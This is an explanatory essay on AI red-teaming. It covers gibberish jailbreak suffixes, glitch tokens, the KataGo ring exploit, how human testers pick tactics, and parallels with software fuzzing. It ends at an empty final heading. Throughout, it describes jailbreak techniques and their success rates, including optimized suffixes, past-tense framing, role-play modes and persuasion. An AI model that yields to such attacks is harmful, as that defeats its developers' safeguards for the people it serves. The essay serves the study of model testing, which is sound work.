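# AI failures that human red-teamers miss, and the search methods that find them

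## What testers look for and what they may miss

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail in order to learn how it fails. Developers do it before they release a model and outside researchers do it afterwards, by hand or with programs that generate the attempts. The practice has little settled theory, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes its aim as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of the harm a system might do. Testers find it hard to judge their own coverage because they draw their ideas of what to try largely from experience with people. In 2023, researchers published three failures that were found in other ways.

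Human testers may miss gibberish suffixes. A chatbot that declines a harmful request will sometimes comply if the same request ends in a short string of near-nonsense. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that builds such strings against small open models, and found that the strings also worked on several commercial chatbots at the time.

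Another is the glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and it replied with the word "distribute". OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but the problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday example. A model describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", without the space. They also cite other people's posts about glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which they did not test.

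The last example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting the program to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

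### How a model receives text, and how much a tester can see

A language model works on tokens rather than letters. Tokens are fixed pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, and a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 256,000 in Gemma. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The network uses the embeddings to compute intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A human reader hardly notices the missing space in "fortawesome", but it gives the model a different token with a different embedding.

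The gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a small change in the input would change a chosen score, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. Someone who can compute it has a fair idea of which changes are worth trying before testing them.

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A tester who can inspect weights and gradients has white-box access, and one who sees only outputs has black-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more strictly, as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It classes attacks as gray-box when the attacker's knowledge falls between that and almost none. Wang and colleagues' attack was gray-box. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but their attack did not use its weights.

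### Three questions that run together

Calling a failure "inhuman" or "alien" can mean that it involves an unexpected trigger, that it involves a nonhuman error, or that people can't understand it even after somebody has pointed it out. An unexpected trigger is an input that a tester drawing on experience of people is unlikely to try. A nonhuman error is one that a competent person given the same input would not make. A repeatable failure that involves either or both counts as a nonhuman failure mode, whether or not people can understand it afterwards.

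| Failure | Would a person think of the input? | Would a competent person make the error? | Can a person understand it once shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | Very unlikely | No; someone who had declined the request would not give way to a string of junk | In part; some suffixes contain readable fragments |
| Glitch token | Unlikely as a test, though a user may type one by chance | No; copying a short string is easy | Yes, with some knowledge of how models learn tokens |
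| Go exploit | Apparently nobody had, though KataGo had been public since 2019 | No; strong players see the capture coming | Yes as a strategy; the cause inside the network is less clear |

The Go case shows that a failure nobody thinks of can still be easy enough to learn. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness in KataGo before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years. Yet one of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without computer help.

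Human testers can also think of inputs that cause errors that look unlike a person's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists past-tense framing among the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) that people discovered by hand. Few people who refuse to explain how to do something dangerous would then explain how others used to do it.

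Researchers understand some of these failures better than others. Zou and colleagues found that part of one suffix was a clumsy request to begin the reply with agreement, which is roughly what their program was optimizing for. Other suffixes had less structure. Glitch tokens baffled their discoverers. According to a later review in the comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the copy of the original post on the forum LessWrong, the mechanism was not obvious at the time but has since been understood: the vocabulary contained strings that hardly appeared in the training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about them.

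### The argument, and what would count against it

The case for looking beyond human testers rests on four premises:

1. Testers propose inputs that resemble what would fool a person.
2. Some failures lie far from such inputs.
3. Those failures matter.
4. Other ways of searching reach them.

Researchers often state that human red-teamers miss some failures, but they test this less often. Panfilov and colleagues write that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that white-box attacks find. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes the milder claim that human-driven testing may overlook certain lines of attack. Both remarks are background to other work and neither is supported by a measurement, so the premises behind this conclusion need separate evidence.

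Testers' own accounts give some support to the claim about their habits. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers described third-person role play and stripping a request of its context, both of which might well work on a human gatekeeper. They also described massive data injection, which doesn't resemble any trick people play on each other. Their choices reflected organizational priorities as well as individual creativity, so a tester may skip strange inputs simply because nobody asked for them. Testing conditions also vary a good deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier manual exercises by the participants' expertise, the number of participants (from under 100 to 1,000 or more), and whether the organizers restricted their methods. Logs showing that testers regularly tried random strings, rare tokens or broken encodings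 when free to choose their methods would be evidence against the claim.

If every gibberish suffix had a plain-language equivalent that worked as well, the failures it triggers would not really be "far" from human inputs, and testers would lose nothing by sticking to plain language. Zou and colleagues provide a rough check. On 388 harmful requests, they compared one machine-built suffix with an instruction that anybody might write, telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". The instruction succeeded on 5.7% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4, while the suffix succeeded on 47.4% and 29.1%. The instruction was clearly weaker on those 2023 models, but a patient human might have written a better one. One of the researchers also improved on the program's results by rewording the readable part of the prompts for requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5.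 With 30 seconds for each, the researcher got nearly all of them through.

The premise that these failures matter is perhaps the easiest to doubt. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that anyone trying to stop a product from saying offensive things should start with prompts that users might realistically type, and leave the crazy edge cases for later. That is a fair point about priorities, but Tang and colleagues observe that glitch strings can appear in product names, database fields and code identifiers, where they cause errors without any attacker. Panfilov and colleagues conceded in 2025 that jailbroken models had caused limited real-world harm, if any, but were concerned about what more capable and more autonomous systems would make possible. Strange failures would not matter if they never turned up in ordinary use and attackers always had an easier way in.

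Automating a search does not guarantee that it will find failures people miss. Many automated attackers are language models whose prompts contain human-written examples, and according to Panfilov and colleagues they broadly reproduce human strategies. The same researchers name human discoveries that do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) states that manual work remains critical for finding new kinds of attack. None of this refutes the premise that some searches reach some failures people miss. That premise would fail if automated searches kept returning what people had already found, or if people found the same failures when given equal time and access.

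### Why no search can try everything

Suppose a tester wants to try every suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of strings is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. At a trillion strings a second the job would take some 3 × 10⁷⁴ years. A different vocabulary changes the figure without changing the situation: Llama 2's 32,000 tokens give about 10⁹⁰ strings, Gemma's 256,000 about 10¹⁰⁸.

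The difficulty of finding a failure by drawing strings at random depends on the share *p* of strings that cause one, not on the total number of strings. Random drawing needs about 1/*p* attempts on average, so if one string in a hundred caused a failure, a tester would need about 100. The program of Zou and colleagues evaluated 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. If one string in a billion caused a failure, there would be around 10⁸⁵ such strings, but 256,000 random draws would still have a more than 99.9% chance of missing them all.

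A search for rare failures has to favour some strings over others, and its success depends mostly on how it chooses them. Two properties describe any search, human or automated. The proposal rule is the method for choosing the next input, and the feedback signal is the information each attempt provides.

A small change in how a search method proposes candidates can greatly raise its success rate. Zou and colleagues compared their method with an older one, AutoPrompt, using the same number of steps and candidates per step for both. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and looks for a better token to put there, while the newer method considers replacements at all 20 positions. AutoPrompt got the open model Vicuna-7B to produce 25% of the target strings exactly, and the newer method got it to produce 88%.

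How rare a failure is also depends on how prompts are proposed. Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens, the usual source of glitches, typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. A tester drawing single tokens at random would expect to find one within 100 to 1,000 tries, but might never find one by typing ordinary sentences. A vocabulary is even small enough to test in full. Rumbelow and Watkins gave a GPT-3 model all 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary, one at a time. Testing every pair of tokens would have taken 2.5 billion prompts.

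Human testers and search programs also get different feedback. A person at a chat window gets a reply, and twenty refusals in a row give little sign of which attempt came closest. The suffix program gets a probability for every candidate and a gradient that points to promising replacements, so it can build on a near miss that a human tester would dismiss as another refusal. Computing that gradient requires access to the model's weights. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained learned from the results of whole games and could also query KataGo's network for its likely next move.

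Researchers sometimes discover a failure while looking for something else. Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping GPT's token embeddings to see whether tokens with related meanings lie close together. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same few odd strings kept appearing. They thought of asking ChatGPT about the strings only after a web search turned up nothing useful.

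## How human red-teamers choose what to try

Few human testers write down how they pick their next input, so researchers have to infer this from transcripts, interviews and organizers' instructions. In a large early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic analysed 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on the company's chat models.

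### From the brief to the next attempt

Anthropic asked the workers to get an AI assistant to behave badly and say offensive or harmful things. It encouraged creativity, discouraged obvious profanity and offered four sample topics, including asking for help with a bank robbery and having the assistant discuss a subject as an extremist would. Each worker typed a short description of the planned attack and then started a conversation. The assistant gave two replies to each message, and the worker picked the more harmful one before writing again. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful) and started the next one, usually on a new topic. Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

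Showing two replies gave the workers twice as many chances to see a failure, but they had to judge for themselves whether they had found one. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the transcripts, they and the workers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With such uncertain feedback, a tester can easily drop a promising approach or persist with a poor one.

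People who attack models for their own amusement follow a looser version of the same loop. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, starting with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. One participant described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error". Another compared the work to alchemy, because you mix things whose purpose you don't know and see what sticks. Apart from the professionals, most said one attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Most also had no system for recording their prompts or the results, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change made an attack work.

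Red-teamers took many of their ideas from each other. One participant estimated that perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter were adopting and reworking one another's prompts. A professional red-teamer said that their team tried an academic framework on its first system, then went back to "square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Copying saves time, but it also keeps new attempts close to old ones. A few people can also dominate a crowd's attempts, as when about 50 of Anthropic's workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

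### Tactics borrowed from people and tactics aimed at machines

The interviews and transcripts include tactics a con artist could use unchanged, such as inventing a deadline, claiming an authority he doesn't have, or starting with a small request and working up. They also include tactics that make sense only because the target is a computer system.

| Tactic | Who reports it | Would it work on a person? |
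|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, urgency, distraction | Inie and colleagues | Yes |
| Fictional settings and conversations | Inie and colleagues | Often; many frauds depend on an invented situation |
| Escalation | Inie and colleagues | Yes |
| Asking the target to play a malevolent character | Ganguli and colleagues | In part; people will act a villain, but few would give real help with a crime while doing so |
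| Supplying examples for the model to continue | Inie and colleagues | Hardly |
| Tricks that depend on tokens | Inie and colleagues | No |
| Flooding a system with data or simulated users | *Organization Matters* | No |
| Generating prompts with an optimization algorithm | *Organization Matters* | No |

The entries from Inie and colleagues are labels they gave to interview passages on a first reading. Many of the strategy labels name things that people do to each other, and only one mentions tokens. The researchers mostly chose not to count how many participants used a tactic, because they wanted to map the activity and considered an outlier as interesting as a typical case. Their list therefore shows that testers use both kinds of tactic, but not how often they use either.

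The participants most often described the model as a fortress, and next most often as an object to push around or back into a corner. Some spoke of it as a captive or a servant, but participants did not necessarily imagine a person at the other end. They may have relied on persuasion simply because a chat window accepts ordinary language and persuasion works. Inie and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2024), who built an automatic attack from a catalogue of persuasion techniques in the social sciences and found that it outperformed jailbreak methods focused on algorithms.

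The goal of an exercise also affects which tactics are worth trying. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Schulhoff and colleagues described in 2023, entrants worked through ten levels with different input filters and surrounding prompts. The aim was nearly always to make the model output "I have been PWNED". Inie and colleagues suggest that this fixed goal may have influenced the entrants' strategies, and it probably did. The phrase is harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse it and a tester has little need for a sob story. Getting an exact string past a filter depends more on formatting and wording. A contest like this may produce more machine-directed tactics than an exercise about harmful advice, even with the same participants.

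### How instructions, money and time narrow the search

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compares the instructions from 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and finds that they differ in thirteen ways. Four concern the content of the request: how specific a domain it names, how long it is, and whether it includes examples or definitions of harm. Another five concern the job: the expertise required, the target and how testers reach it, the permitted behaviour, each participant's role, and how results are evaluated. The remaining four are the reporting format, the limits on time and other resources, whether participants work simultaneously, and the incentives.

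Some organizers set rules that exclude whole classes of input. In a 2021 exercise at Meta, testers had to avoid clearly offensive language and keep each message to 30 words, so they could not try very long inputs. Other organizers suggest tactics. In a 2026 study at KAIST, a South Korean university, participants got a card of hints to use if they were stuck, and one hint was to have the model play a devil. A tester who follows that hint is using a humanlike tactic because the organizers supplied it.

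Lists of forbidden words can narrow a search further. In *Organization Matters*, an interview study of practitioners in China, an outside expert on a government project described receiving four to five thousand sensitive terms. His job was to write prompts and see whether the system would reproduce any of them. A tester at a social media company said their team discussed only its assigned keywords. Both were looking for outputs that somebody had already named, and neither list would have led them to a glitch token unless the token happened to produce a banned word.

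Paying red-teamers by the task can encourage repetition. Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some settled on a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, with the term starting with a given letter, and then changed the group and the letter. They were working mechanically through combinations of groups and letters without looking for a new kind of weakness.

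Prizes and scoring rules also affect what red-teamers try. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers a 2025 competition, linked to the UK AI Security Institute, in which at least 1,000 people tried to break AI agents for prize money. The competition's instructions ran to 373 words, more than twice as long as Anthropic's, and directed entrants to five categories of behaviour. Kundu and colleagues held another competition that year in which the score depended on the number of conversational turns, and entries over a set limit scored nothing. That rule discourages gradual escalation, one of the most humanlike tactics. In a 2026 study involving the security company Gray Swan, professionals received $2,000 for ten hours' work. Their instructions were to test as they normally would for a client and prioritise severe vulnerabilities, which gave them good reason to start with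 familiar methods.

The exercises' time limits range from 30 minutes to two weeks. Testers in a short session have little time to learn a particular model's oddities, though none of these studies compares the same testers under different limits. Familiarity with a model can also be a drawback. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* thought that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model let that knowledge guide their search for bugs and become less creative. Another recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that the defending team ought to win. By contrast, one manager encouraged testers to use their imagination, saying that engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online.

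The large crowd in the Anthropic exercise missed at least two kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for a malicious program, although the models had learned partly from Python code. Staff who tested the models informally also found a kind of role-play attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. They could ask a model to enter "4chan mode", after the notoriously offensive message board, and the model would comply. That request is not strange, and the sample topic about talking like an extremist had come close to suggesting it, so human testers can miss failures that people would not find hard to think of.

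### An experiment with simulated testers

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* measured the effect of wording in 22,500 simulated attacks, using language models rather than people as the attackers.

The researchers took five sets of instructions that organizers had written for human testers and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and control their identity or work. Each version came in three levels of detail. The least detailed named the general kind of harm, the middle one named a narrower category, and the most detailed added a specific example. This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3). A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts for each set, and the researchers used each prompt against five target models, for a total of 22,500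 attacks.

The first drafts of the prompts did not work, so the attacker improved them with PAIR, a method in which a model revises its prompt after seeing the target's reply and a score. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the responses on a ten-point scale, and six or more counted as a success. Some responses were unusable, leaving 20,812 for analysis. The rates below are shares of individual attacks.

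| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The dip at medium granularity is an average over types of harm that followed different patterns. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. Success recovered only for psychological harm, from 16.0% at the middle level to 22.7% at the highest. The researchers suggest that a specific request helps an attacker to focus, but can also lead them to a topic with strong safeguards. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, success with physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions went beyond the general category.

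The levels also differ in subject, which makes the effect of detail harder to isolate. "Autonomy harm" at the lowest level became copyright infringement at the middle one, and the specific example was reproducing a long passage from a novel. A model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker for novels than for people's freedom to make decisions, however precisely the task is described.

The results for examples and definitions need similar caution. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the granularity, but examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only two of the five originals had examples and only two had definitions, so some other feature of those texts could explain the difference. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the statistical analysis accounted for the other factors. One explanation the researchers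 offer is that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough.

The kind of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. A typical change of target model shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by about 1.24. The main patterns held when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as either the attacker or the target.

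Instructions seem likely to affect people too, since decades of psychological research show that the framing of a problem changes people's answers. But the size and even the direction of each effect could differ, and the researchers say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. A success rate also doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. Instructions with examples may do well because every attack imitates the examples. The experiment supports the claim that wording influences what a search finds, but it did not measure whether wording leads testers towards inputs that would fool a person.

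### Do experienced testers leave humanlike tactics behind?

Some red-teamers use methods that have little to do with fooling a person. One university researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* generates prompts with discrete optimization algorithms, which search over separate choices such as tokens, when he has white-box access. When he has only black-box access, he uses methods that don't need gradients. An engineer on a virtual try-on app said her team simulated many users sending commands at once and tested the app over weak network connections.

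Testers also include odd inputs because customers type them. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models. For products such as banking chatbots, some test sets include irrelevant or nonsensical queries, because real users will "try anything". Those tests check whether the system recognizes that a request is off-topic and declines it helpfully. They would catch a chatbot that gives nonsensical answers to such queries, but a handful of them is unlikely to include one of the rare strings that make a model give a forbidden answer.

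We don't know how often experienced testers make this shift, partly because of what researchers chose to study. Inie and colleagues defined red-teaming as manual work only. Ganguli and colleagues treated attacks that seem arbitrary and unintelligible to humans as a different kind from the ones they were considering. The review of 228 exercises left out white-box methods that involve no prompts or fine-tuning, since these have no instructions to compare. This literature would therefore contain few gibberish attacks even if testers used them every day. Ganguli and colleagues sorted their crowdworkers' attacks by the harm sought, such as hate speech or violence, rather than by tactic. Anthropic released those attacks, so somebody could count the random strings and broken encodings among them.

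The evidence therefore suggests that most manual testers write readable requests, often variations on something they or others have tried, within limits that an organizer has set. It doesn't support the stronger claim that all testers propose inputs resembling what would fool a person. Testers who work this way are unlikely to try a 20-token string of junk, whether or not they think of the model as a person. They might still find such strings if someone paid them to look and gave them suitable tools.

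Of 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate, poor in performance or unsuited to their needs. One objected that automated tools could not accurately judge some harmful content, a complaint about recognizing failures rather than proposing inputs. Another tester used automation more narrowly. He gave ChatGPT a piece of misinformation and had it write many variants to feed to the system under test, and his whole team adopted the method. The researcher who uses optimization algorithms thought that even a good automated tool would need experts from different fields to supply its first examples.

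## What software fuzzing finds that hand-written tests miss

Software engineers were comparing hand-written tests with machine-made ones long before chatbots existed. Their best-known automated method is fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs. The name dates from autumn 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a phone line during a thunderstorm that kept adding stray characters to what he typed. Miller recalls in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (2008) that he was surprised the noise crashed Unix programs people used every day. He offered the problem to his students as a course project. Three groups tried it, and two failed to crash anything.

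### Random characters against Unix programs

Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to 88 programs, including text editors, compilers and the mail program, on seven versions of Unix (*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, 1989). They used twelve kinds of input, ranging from 1,000 printable characters to 100,000 characters of every sort. On the six systems where they tested more than one program, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The lowest rate, 12 of 49 programs, was on AIX, a commercial product that IBM had already tested.

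Many of the crashes came from ordinary mistakes, such as setting aside memory for a short piece of text and never checking whether the input fitted. One sorting program allowed 50 characters for each word and crashed on longer ones. The Internet worm, which had recently spread through Unix machines, exploited the same kind of flaw.

Random testing crashed the command shell csh on one system. When csh could not find an earlier command that the user had asked it to repeat, it copied the user's text into an error message. The printing routine then treated a percent sign in that text as an instruction to print a number that csh had not supplied. Once random testing had exposed the bug, the researchers wrote a variant by hand that asked for a number 888,888,888 characters wide, and it hung most versions of the shell.

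Programmers had not written such tests partly because they had not expected such input. The equation formatter eqn relied on every character having a code below 128, and a higher one sent it to the wrong place in memory. A debugger looped forever if its input stopped in the middle of a line. Miller and colleagues guess that its author thought this unlikely, or found it awkward to handle. A programmer who doesn't expect an input has no reason to handle it in the code or to test for it.

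Users also failed to report bugs that tests had missed. In an informal survey of Miller's department, all but one of the people who replied had run into bugs they never reported, and about two-thirds of those bugs were serious. Some said that working around a bug took less time than reporting it, and others expected nobody to look at the report.

Fuzzing also kept finding bugs after the problem had been publicized. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited* and found that the systems had improved noticeably but still failed at significant rates. Miller and two colleagues tried again in 2020. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), problems with division by zero and the end of a file had disappeared, but tools written in Rust, a more modern language, were no more reliable than those written in C.

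### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random input seldom gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* sets out the loop used by AFL, a widely copied fuzzer. With some detail added from AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older design document that AFL's successor project still hosts, it runs as follows:

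1. Load some sample files, called seeds, into a queue.
2. Take the next file and trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
3. Make altered copies. Early changes are systematic, such as flipping each bit in turn or adding small numbers. Later ones are random combinations, including splices of two files.
4. Run the program on each copy and record every jump from one block of code to another.
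5. Add a copy to the queue if it caused a jump not seen before, or a markedly different number of repeats of a known one. Discard the others, apart from those that crash the program.
6. Return to step 2.

The fuzzer can assemble a valid file piece by piece without any information about the format, because each correct piece lets the program reach more code. AFL's developer compared several versions of the loop on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. Each search began with a dummy text file.

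| Search | Jumps reached | Most advanced file produced |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 163 | None |
| Blind fuzzing, one round | 205 | First 2 bytes of one edit format |
| Blind fuzzing, long run | 265 | First 4 bytes of another format |
| Keeping files that reach new blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid list of edits |
| Keeping files that make new jumps | 2,070 | A list with one group of edits |
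| AFL's full method | 2,597 | A list with four groups of edits |

This result comes from one program, tested by AFL's own developer. In a second comparison, which started from a valid file, AFL's full method found one crash and the other versions found none. That is weak evidence that the full method finds more bugs, though the difference in how much code the versions reached is large.

A single comparison can still block the search. Suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with one particular four-byte value, and it checks all four bytes at once. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing needs on average

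256⁴ = 2³² = 4,294,967,296 tries.

Coverage doesn't help here, because a guess with three correct bytes follows the same path through the program as a guess with none. But if the program checks the bytes one after another, the first correct byte leads to new code. The fuzzer keeps that file and moves on to the second byte. With random guesses at the right byte each time, it needs about

4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

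A fuzzer that randomly picks which of the four bytes to change needs about 4,096 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, this search would take about four seconds, compared with about 50 days for blind guessing.

In *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass* (2016), a member of AFL's mailing list proposed rewriting programs to compare large values piece by piece, which makes them run somewhat slower. Three weeks later, *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) announced a tool that did this automatically. Checksums are harder for fuzzers to get past because a checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the file, so almost any mutation creates a mismatch and the program rejects the file. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) lists checksums and fixed values, such as four-byte ones, as two common obstacles for fuzzers.

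When a program checks four bytes at once, a fuzzer that has three of them right gets the same result as one that has none right. Comparing the bytes one at a time lets the fuzzer detect partial matches. A chatbot's refusal similarly doesn't show how close a prompt came to working. In a suffix search, the gradient can help by indicating which changes to the suffix are likely to bring the prompt closer.

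### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

A tester can recognize a crash without knowing what the program should have printed. To recognize a wrong answer, the tester needs what software engineers call a test oracle, a way of determining the right answer. A person can't check every result when a fuzzer produces millions of inputs. Miller and colleagues avoided the need for an oracle by counting any run that ended normally as a success, whatever the program printed.

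Differential testing gets around this by giving the same input to several systems that should agree. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used it to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their generator, Csmith, writes a random C program. Several compilers translate it, and each translation prints a number that summarizes its results. If one number differs from the majority, the compiler that produced that translation probably made a mistake. This comparison only works if the program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and 52 more where compilers may choose between options.

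In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. A version of the GCC compiler that shipped with the Ubuntu operating system produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. In *Random testing of open source C compilers*, Yang (2014) later reported a total of over 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler.

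Csmith found the most distinct crashes with programs that averaged 81 kilobytes, far longer than a person would normally write to test one feature. Yang and colleagues think long programs work well partly because so many features can interact in them. The team also shaped the search by hand, tuning 80 probabilities until the random programs "looked right", with a reasonable mix of features such as loops and arithmetic.

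A generator also tends to produce certain kinds of programs, and it can stop finding new bugs. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, wrote in July 2019 that he had run a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a mistranslation. Compilers can stop failing on the kind of program that one generator writes and still have other bugs.

Voting also fails if every system makes the same mistake. Yang and colleagues had never seen even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and they attribute this to differences in how compilers represent programs internally. Language models may be less independent than compilers. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots, so a vote among those models could have missed the failure.

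Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester knows how the answers to two inputs should be related, without knowing either answer. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for *x* and for π − *x*. DeepTest, which tests the neural networks in self-driving cars, applies this idea to pictures, using what *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) describes as a basic set of image transformations. If a car steers left at a bend but steers right when the same photograph is slightly darker, at least one answer is wrong.

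The same test would flag the mismatched answers about "fort awesome" and "fortawesome". But someone first has to decide that deleting the space shouldn't change the meaning, which isn't always true of product names. Metamorphic testing therefore still relies on human judgement, but one judgement can cover thousands of inputs.

### Looking for the equivalent of code coverage in a neural network

Counting lines of code says little about a neural network, because the network performs much the same calculations on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the units that each produce one activation. As *RobOT* (2021) defines it, a neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests *T*, a threshold *t* and an activation *f*(*x*, *n*) of neuron *n* on input *x*,

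neuron coverage = (number of neurons *n* with *f*(*x*, *n*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*) ÷ (total number of neurons).

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It takes several networks trained for the same task and uses their gradients to alter an input so that the networks disagree and more neurons become active. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. The resulting inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

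*TensorFuzz* (2018) is closer to AFL. It also mutates inputs and keeps those that produce new behaviour, but it counts behaviour as new when the network's activations are far enough from the nearest activations produced by earlier inputs.

Neuron coverage has not held up well as a guide. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to covering every neuron, and adds that failures still turned up after coverage reached 100%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepXplore's advantage over random inputs, because coverage depends on the network and the threshold. But a measure that 25 random inputs can nearly maximize gives a search little guidance. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* concludes that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising coverage is a sensible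 goal.

Part of the problem is that a neuron is a poor counterpart to a line of code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual argument for the comparison: tests that reach more statements are more likely to find a fault, so a network's tests should reach as many neuron states as possible. Unexecuted code is a real gap because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. But an active neuron may contribute to thousands of outputs, and we learn little about the rest by seeing it active for one of them.

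Researchers have tried finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range into sections, looking for values outside the usual range, or counting combinations of neurons, but these have not settled the matter. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of a criterion that was meant to improve on the older ones.

Code coverage can be misleading in ordinary software too. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs generated by Csmith to GCC's own tests, the share of lines executed rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The researchers had expected a much larger rise and called the result negative. But the random programs found bugs in code that the existing tests already ran, by running it in unusual combinations.

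### What carries over to AI models

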